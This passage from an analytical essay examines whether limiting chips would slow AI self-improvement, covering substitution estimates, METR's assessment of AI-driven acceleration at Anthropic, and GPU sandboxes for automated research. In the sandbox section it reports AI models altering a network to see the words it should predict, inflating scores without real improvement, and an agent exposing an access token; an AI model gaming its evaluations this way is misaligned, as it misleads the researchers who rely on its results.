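Finally, Davidson warns against extrapolating too far from the estimates. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This weakens the sceptics' case and, equally, any confidence that σ is close to 1.

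Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40%. He defines this as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Eth, had been more optimistic about the strength of the feedback loop from automated research, arguing that it could overcome diminishing returns. That paper assumed σ = 1, which Davidson now thinks is probably a little too high.

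He adds that the difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 hardly matters early in an explosion. This is only roughly true. In the formula with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds research up about 10 times at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1. A 100,000-fold increase speeds it up about 20 and 316 times, respectively.

### What a cut in chips would do

Whether research can explode on a fixed stock of chips is a separate question from whether removing chips would slow it. Suppose research labour has already grown 100-fold, and a restriction then halves only experiment compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, the formula gives a fall in research effort of about 50% at σ = 0.5, 29% at σ = 1 and 3% at Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58. On these numbers, restricting experiment compute would have little effect if σ is high.

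But artificial researchers run on chips too. If the restriction also halves inference compute, and people by then do a negligible part of the work, effort falls by half whatever σ is, because the formula has constant returns to scale and every input has been halved. Moving the remaining chips between inference and experiments cannot recover the loss if the company had already divided them well. A high σ therefore helps a developer much more when it is short of chips only for experiments than when it is short of chips for inference as well. This makes the first premise of the case for control safer when the restriction covers all of a company's compute, although better algorithms would still raise what the remaining chips can do.

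### Where research compute goes now

Some writers look for an answer in how companies divide their compute. The 10% share for final training runs at OpenAI in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which reconstructed the company's cloud spending that year from press reports about documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also reported $1 billion for research, but its accounts spread that cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) spending, including training, $5 billion.

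It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released or announced. For the largest run, GPT-4.5's, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Its estimate for all the final runs was roughly $500 million. The rest of the $5 billion went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

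These figures also conflict with Whitfill and Wu's ratio. If OpenAI booked $3 billion as training and its final runs cost about $500 million, it must have spent most of the $3 billion on something other than final runs. The rest of R&D compute was about nine times as large as final runs alone, while Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third as large. An error of the same size in every year would not affect σ, because the constant in the regression absorbs it. A shift towards experiments over the decade would affect both estimates, and nobody outside the companies knows whether there was one.

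Like OpenAI, two much smaller Chinese companies spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock-market filings to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is very uncertain. These figures are in dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap between the two in actual computation is probably smaller.

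If companies spend sensibly, an input's share of the research budget shows roughly how much 1% more of it would add. A large share for experiments therefore implies that a small cut in experiments would hurt now. It does not show what would happen if AI labour became a hundred times more abundant, because the same share today is compatible with any σ. Companies whose supply of chips grows every year also have little reason to find out how few experiments they could manage with.

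The shares are more useful for judging what a restriction would have to cover. A rule that limited only the size of final training runs would leave around nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 research compute unrestricted. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

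### Gains that appear only at large scale

Finding a better algorithm takes compute, and benefiting from one may too. An earlier study estimated that the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain piece by piece in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but could not do it with small models.

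Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. For each, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they did not test, they estimate a total gain of less than 100-fold for small training runs.

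Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. One is the switch from an earlier type of network to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) for the Transformer. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The post-2017 Transformer refinements they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

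The other change is in how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that developers should put most of it into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow equally. Following the 2020 advice wastes little compute in a small training run but more in a large one.

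Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the algorithmic improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could account for multiply to a factor of 3,360. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, a developer confined to small runs would have missed most of a decade's progress, which strongly supports the idea that limiting chips could slow AI. It also offers an answer to Davidson's point about the past ten years. Algorithmic progress may have kept its pace because training runs kept growing, not because researchers could manage with fewer large experiments.

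The 88% figure is extrapolated from tiny models to enormous ones. If the extrapolation is sound, small experiments were enough to reveal an advantage that matters mostly at large scale, much as Davidson hopes. A sceptic who doubts that small experiments can do this must also doubt the 88% figure. The Chinchilla correction is a reason for caution. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because their test models were too small.

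Cunningham and colleagues accept this evidence but reply that labs may have found methods suited to large runs only because compute was growing, and that reply applies here too. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that what people invent depends on which resources are scarce or plentiful. If chips had been scarce, nobody could even have checked that such methods worked.

Research on image recognition gives the reply some support. An earlier study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7 per year. So efficiency at a modest, fixed level of ability kept improving while the field focused on larger models. But researchers also had more compute each year to find those improvements.

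### Experiments that could settle it

In a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AI researchers, each better than the best human researcher. They argue that the debate so far rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

The most direct experiment would be for an AI company to give its teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, list this among their requests to companies but acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour but not the human staff. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

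The survey would probably struggle to estimate σ. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Larger changes separate the cases much better. A team that kept its researchers but lost nine-tenths of its experiment compute would retain 18% of its research effort at σ = 0.5 and 43% at σ = 2. That test would also resemble a chip restriction more closely than any study of companies whose compute was growing, and it would free up chips for the company's other teams.

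Another advantage of varying AI labour is that a company can multiply it by a hundred overnight, which it cannot do with people. But this would measure only what current models can do with more thinking time. To test Davidson's claim about cleverer researchers, the company would have to give some teams a better model instead of more copies of the same one. The trial would also have to run long enough for teams to adapt. A team that loses most of its compute will probably work as before for the first few weeks, only with fewer experiments. If it later finds ways to learn more from each experiment, a short trial would underestimate σ.

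## What measured acceleration at AI companies says about compute

Controlled trials of this kind have only been proposed, but there is now some evidence from inside a leading company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records to judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, that AI was probably the main reason, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. These findings don't show that the loop no longer depends much on chips.

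### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed roughly 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents over time. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

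The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it covers newer models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration obvious but concedes that the released models alone allow another reading, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The strongest evidence against that reading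 comes from the unreleased models, whose results outsiders cannot check.

METR also gives reasons the measured acceleration could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how quickly the models' real-world effects were growing.

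### How much of it came from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

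The most dramatic figures come from the weakest evidence, informal Slack polls of employees. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gives these answers very little weight, because respondents put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a better method, in which a third party interviews employees and managers, above all those who understand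 exactly what each notion of "uplift" means.

In September, Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, as estimated by its own models. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the early ones. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

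A company's public figures call for caution even when they are modest. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly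 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR acknowledges a similar problem with its own assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both quite unsure how to combine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

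The public therefore has to take the 80% largely on trust. METR accepts no payment for its work, although the AI companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models. Its conclusion is more credible than a company's own claim, but the published evidence is too limited for anyone else to reproduce the split between AI and other causes.

### Why chips could still matter

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Training compute could still have kept growing as quickly as before, and the finding does not cover the compute Anthropic used for experiments or for running AI researchers.

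*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives industry-wide growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for efficiency. If the two can simply be multiplied, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year. This is a rough calculation, and Anthropic's own rates may differ. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate would mean effective compute growing about 140-fold a year (13.5 to the power of 1.9). If training compute still grew 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold, which is 3.1 times its old pace on a logarithmic scale.

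Even then, about 30% of the progress would come from training compute, down from 58%. A developer whose training compute stopped growing would lose that 30% directly, whether or not AI had caused the acceleration.

The larger question is why efficiency improved so much faster. METR had expected any substantial acceleration to require a notable increase in some other input, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. AI labour and compute for research are both such inputs, and they probably grew together.

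Tadepalli, whose earlier model of an intelligence explosion left out experiment compute, makes it central in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas and more code, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test the results. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

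If AI doubles research labour and the company doubles research compute to match, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. If the 80% that METR credits to AI is the joint effect of AI and the extra chips, AI's share is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half, and sees this as a reason to favour rules that restrict research compute.

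Applying the same formula to the rough figures above gives an estimate of what such a restriction might have done. If research compute had stayed on its old trend, AI would have had to raise research labour about eightfold for software to progress 3.1 times as fast. That is twice the gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the survey behind the fourfold figure, though less than they claimed in October. If research compute had grown in step with labour, a 3.1-fold rise in labour would have been enough. If Anthropic had achieved the 3.1-fold rise without the additional chips, software would have progressed about 1.9 times as fast as before, and overall progress would have been about 1.4 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times.

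Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is the weak point in his estimate. If chips were scarce or expensive, the company may have added fewer than the formula implies, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. The exponents are also assumptions, and the formula sets σ at exactly 1, in the middle of a range that nobody has narrowed down. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact split. It holds as long as Anthropic gave its more productive researchers noticeably more compute, which seems likely. The company could probably afford it. By the figures in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026.

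OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of research compute spent on internal coding inference shows how quickly a company can move chips between uses. As a hypothetical example, the share could have risen from 0.2% to 20% in those six months. Even then, training compute could have stayed on its old trend if the total stock of chips was growing fast enough, and anyone who looked only at training would have concluded that compute had nothing to do with the acceleration. Training compute alone is therefore a poor measure of how much hardware the loop uses. OpenAI's figure does not prove that the agents sped up research, or that Anthropic shifted its compute in the same way.

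METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Even if METR is right, a company that expects to receive plenty of chips will show no sign of a shortage, so the finding is little evidence of what would happen if someone cut the supply.

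For the same reason, a doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, which would require a strength of roughly 15% per index point. A company can speed up with a much weaker loop if its revenue and stock of chips are both growing.

### Slower progress on real work

Some of the measured speed-up may be specific to benchmarks. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the popular charts suggest, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. It also fell well behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Naam blames benchmark design. Because a program has to be able to mark each answer right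 or wrong, benchmarks favour tidy problems over the messy ones that fill most of a working day.

METR accepts part of this criticism by limiting its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. But Naam's evidence does not directly contradict the finding about Anthropic. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released anything as detailed as OpenAI has. Four months is also a short time to establish a trend. Both findings could be true, since agents might be bad at long, vaguely defined projects and still make researchers much faster by writing their code and setting up their experiments.

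Naam's data are stronger evidence against forecasts of full automation within a year or so. thezvi suggests that a "naive extrapolation" might put it less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. If the length of real tasks that AI can manage is growing slowly, people will remain part of the self-improvement loop for longer, and the speed of their work will limit how fast it runs.

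### Data and human judgement

If something other than compute limits the loop, restricting chips will achieve less. The two most plausible rivals are data and human judgement.

Data would limit progress if better models needed material that only people can produce, such as expert solutions to hard problems, and people could not produce it any faster. Adding or removing some chips would then make little difference. METR, which had access to Anthropic's records on how efficiently its models learn from data, did not identify data as a significant constraint for the coming year. A shortage of data can also increase demand for compute, because developers now use models to generate part of their training data. OpenAI used some of its research chips for this in 2024. Restricting chips would therefore reduce the supply of synthetic data as well.

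Judgement is probably the more serious rival to compute as the bottleneck. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The agents Salvaggio describes had a similar weakness. A discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, illustrates how this limits the value of faster coding. In its example, engineers spend half their time writing code and half on work that AI cannot speed up, and each piece of code needs both. Making the coding ten times faster lets them finish about 1.8 times as much, and even instantaneous coding would only double their output.

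How much chips matter under such a limit depends on what people are needed for. If they have to design and interpret each experiment, their time limits how many experiments are worth running. A team that can handle 100 experiments a month, with enough chips for 150, could still run all 100 if a restriction took away a third of its chips. If it lost half, it could run 75, a quarter fewer. Compute controls are weakest in this case, although a company that keeps buying expensive chips presumably does not expect to leave many of them idle.

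The effect is the opposite if AI can handle the experiments but cannot tell good ideas from bad ones. Someone in the discussion of Kwa's post describes using AI to test more product ideas, with about the same success rate. Testing another idea for a software product mainly takes code, which AI has made easier to produce, but testing another idea for a new model also takes chips. A laboratory that progresses by trying more ideas at the same success rate needs proportionally more compute, so a restriction on experiments would slow it substantially. The restriction would slow it less if AI learned to reject bad ideas before anyone used chips to test them.

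## How a GPU sandbox serves self-improvement

A company that wants to test thousands of AI-generated ideas has to run new code, some of which is broken and which often no person has read. Agents therefore usually run it in an execution sandbox, away from the company's other systems. Several published experiments show what the sandbox does in the self-improvement loop and how much chip time this takes.

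### What a sandbox consists of

A sandbox is built on a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated set of programs and files that shares the host computer's operating system, so it adds little overhead and starts almost immediately. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so it starts more slowly but isolates the agent's code from the host more thoroughly. The operator can attach accelerators to either one, but many sandboxes have none because agents do much of their work by editing files and running ordinary programs.

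Storage holds the code, the training data and any models the agent saves, and some of it has to be off limits to the agent. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically tests AI-generated research ideas. During its development, AI models several times altered a network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which improves the score without improving the network. In response, the researchers froze the scoring settings. In another task, they kept the scoring code in a separate file that the system could not open.

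Limits on time and spending stop a run from going on too long. Network rules determine which outside addresses the agent can reach, perhaps a code library but not the open web. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let the agent use paid services or rent more machines. Logs record the agent's commands, errors and results. The agent needs them to work out why a run failed, and people need them to check what it did.

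A sandbox can be more open than the word suggests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study that Salvaggio describes, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a Linux virtual machine in Amazon's cloud, full web access, and credits for GPU time. The agents ran experiments on rented GPU machines, so their compute extended well beyond the virtual machine. One agent saved an access token in its code repository, where anyone with read access could have found it.

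### One turn of the cycle

Si and colleagues adapted one of their tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. For their search, they fixed the training time at 25 minutes and scored each idea by how low the model's error was at the end.

The cycle starts when a large language model receives the existing training code and proposes a change in plain words. The model then writes ten alternative drafts of the code. An ordinary computer tries to apply each draft to the existing program and sends back the error message if it fails. The first draft that can be applied goes to a scheduler, which waits for free GPUs and starts the job. Eight GPUs train the small model, and the machine uploads the score and the logs.

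Ideas that beat the original code go into the next prompt, with an instruction to combine their strengths. To avoid getting stuck, the system also prompts the model for completely new ideas that differ from a random sample of old ones. New ideas make up half of the early batches and a smaller share later. One round on this task contains 80 ideas.

| Step | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Propose a change and write the code | The model provider's accelerators, outside the sandbox |
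| Apply the code and schedule the run | Ordinary processors |
| Train the small model | Eight GPUs in the sandbox |
| Measure its error | The same GPUs, briefly |
| Keep or discard the idea | Ordinary processors |

The large model runs outside the sandbox, usually in its provider's data centre, and the sandbox reaches it over the network. A sandbox with no GPU can therefore be part of a loop that uses many accelerators. The loop may also depend on two suppliers, one for the model and one for the sandbox. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

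A developer can avoid the first supplier by running a model with published weights on its own chips. Si and colleagues used two such models, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B, to generate ideas, and the best ideas from each improved on the starting code. But GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI has not published, wrote the code to implement those ideas, so the experiment only partly tested whether a developer could do without that supplier.

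### Improvements that need little GPU time

Some ideas need far less than 25 minutes on eight GPUs. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, searches for faster algorithms with much the same cycle. Gemini models write candidate programs, and an evaluator scores them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says the user typically provides this evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only the highest-ranking correct programs return to the database used for the next prompts.

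Kernels suit this method well because a program can check the answer and the running time. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a similar system for GPU kernels. The system's evaluator reports whether the code compiled, whether the results were correct, how fast it ran and what errors occurred. The test needs a real chip, but it takes a tiny fraction of the time of a training run, because a kernel is only a small piece of one.

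Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the search made one important kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. But 1% of a run the size that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5 would be roughly 0.9 to 4 million chip-hours. A search that used several thousand chip-hours could save hundreds of times that amount, though only for a company that does such large runs.

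Other searches may need no accelerators in the sandbox. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a developer can test such rules on a simulated data centre. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, and developers can check circuit designs on ordinary processors.

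Agents can improve their own tooling in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier experiments includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has coding agents rewrite their own code and keeps the versions that score well on programming tests. The model's weights stay the same, so the sandbox does no training, but every test uses inference, which requires accelerators elsewhere.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. It reported that a search for better cache policies, which decide what a computer keeps in fast memory, took two days instead of months of human work. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are successes that the vendor chose to report, so they don't show how often the method fails. Google now also sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud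 service. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) introduced a limited preview on Google Cloud, and the service became generally available in July 2026.

People who can write a good evaluator may be the scarce input in this kind of search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and goals that would lead it to valid solutions. A shortage of chips would do little to slow that part of the work.

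### Searching for better ways to train

Changes to training itself take more compute to test, but the smallest tests need only one GPU. In March 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which agents repeatedly edit the training code of nanochat, a small language model. Each pass is short, and a program scores the result on training loss or efficiency. In a history of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) cites autoresearch's speed-ups of nanochat as anecdotal evidence that agents can contribute to AI research.

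Si and colleagues used more hardware. Ten rounds of 80 ideas, at 25 minutes per idea on eight GPUs, come to at most 2,700 GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, that would cost $4,000 to $8,000, plus the cost of the large model. The best recipe, from Claude Opus 4.5, reached the speedrun's target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the starting code.

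That result looks much less impressive next to the human record, which was under 2.1 minutes by December 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since dozens of contributors had worked on the speedrun for over a year and the agents had ten rounds. In a second task, a search with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's math accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course had reached 68.8% on the same task, though a class assignment is an easier standard to beat than a public speedrun.

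Feedback from running the code helped. With GPT-5 and the same number of ideas, the search that learned from earlier results clearly beat one that drew all its ideas independently. But the search stopped improving early with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, and kept improving over more rounds only with Opus 4.5. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones might go further.

Si and colleagues also tried training a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas, using the experimental scores as its reward. This took more than ten times the GPU time of the prompt-based search. Each training step on the NanoGPT task tested 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs, and 68 steps would come to as much as 29,000 GPU-hours. The average idea improved, but the best did not. The model had mostly learned to propose safe ideas, and by the end 119 of the 128 were versions of two simple changes.

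METR (2026) compared the cost-effectiveness of agents and people in the NanoGPT experiment whose levelling-off Cunningham and colleagues discuss. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

The six runs began from the speedrun's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent had continuous access to four H100 nodes, servers that normally hold eight chips each. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At METR's rough human cost of $2,500 per 1% of speed-up, even the highest horizon means that agent and human costs are equal at a gain of only about 1.2%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final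 code, which showed that they were only random variation between runs.

Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. If the share is 80%, doubling the price of chip time makes the same search cost 80% more. However, METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since an agent with chips always available has no reason to ration them. Agents with less hardware might have found nearly as much. METR also doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the largest speed-up the agents achieved, which suggests that they were short of good ideas rather than chips.

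That limit may not hold for every system. Kirgis and colleagues mention a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect, which reports that its agents beat its human baseline on the same speedrun. As of April 2026, the official records credit AI agents with four of 77 improvements, each shared with a person. One agent discovered that a setting had not been taking effect in the compiled code for months. METR rates all four improvements as shallow to moderate, much like recent human contributions. Nobody has disclosed how much compute they took or how many attempts failed.

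### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer has 10,000 GPU-hours, worth $15,000 to $30,000 at the same prices. A run like Si and colleagues' takes 3.3 GPU-hours, so the developer can do about 3,000 runs. Training results vary by chance, which two of METR's agents failed to take into account, and a small gain may show up only in the average of several runs. The last column below therefore assumes five runs per idea.

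| GPU-hours per run | Runs | Ideas tested |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 33 | 300 | 60 |
| 333 | 30 | 6 |

If one idea in 100 is useful, the developer can expect to find six useful ideas with the smallest runs. With runs ten times larger, the expected number is 0.6, and the whole budget may well produce none.

"Ten times larger" can also mean a model with ten times as many parameters. If the training data grows in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, each run takes about 100 times as much compute, which moves the developer directly to the bottom row of the table.

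A developer would test many ideas in small runs and repeat only the promising ones at a larger size. Half of the compute budget would go to 1,500 small runs, and the other half to 15 runs a hundred times larger. This keeps most of the breadth of a search that uses only small runs, provided that results in small runs predict results in larger ones. Whether they do is the main uncertainty about sandbox research.

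### From small models to large ones

Si and colleagues did not test their best recipes on larger models or other data, and they acknowledge that the gains may not carry over. On the mathematics task, Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler training rule beat the standard one, then got most of its remaining gain from tuning the settings. Both improvements could be specific to one small model and one set of problems.

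The speedrun's third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), which developers later used to train the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. People invented Muon, not agents, but it is a clear case of a test on a tiny model producing something valuable for a huge one.

Muon, though, is an example selected because it succeeded. METR warns that what helps a 124-million-parameter model probably differs a lot from what matters above 100 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the most valuable algorithms save more compute as training runs grow. A search that ranks ideas by one small run each could easily discard such an algorithm, because its advantage would still be slight. Testing each idea at two or three small sizes would show whether the advantage is growing, but would take more compute per idea.

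How well sandbox results transfer to real models depends on the kind of improvement. A kernel tested on the same chip and matrix sizes that the real model uses will save the expected time, because the test runs part of the real job. METR expects that developers can also cheaply check some gains in inference and in post-training (the training that follows pretraining). New pretraining methods are harder to check because their effect on a leading model may become clear only after millions of dollars' worth of training. Developers can therefore use a sandbox to find candidate methods, but not to confirm that they work.

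### Open-ended research with budget to spare

All the searches above had a score to improve, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had only a research question. One question was about controlling the "personality" of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU credits and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who had already studied these questions helped set the budgets and later graded the agents' papers.

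Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments and fixed a fault that kept crashing four rented GPU machines, but they dropped good hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never looked for another in the remaining 110. One agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget, and the other spent 40%.

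More chips would probably not have fixed these papers' problems. Neither agent used all its compute, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments. A modest cut in the GPU allowance might have made no difference either, which weakens the case for slowing this kind of research by rationing sandboxes. But the original authors used far more GPU time on their own work, so an agent as persistent as they were might have reached the limit.

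In a repeat of the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and began to scale up a solution only when most of the money was gone. It still did not produce a new contribution. The agent ran short of inference compute, not experiment compute.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also say that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions. If most of it is improving measurable scores, the more successful searches by Si and colleagues and AlphaEvolve are a better guide to what sandboxes can contribute.

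### The training run itself

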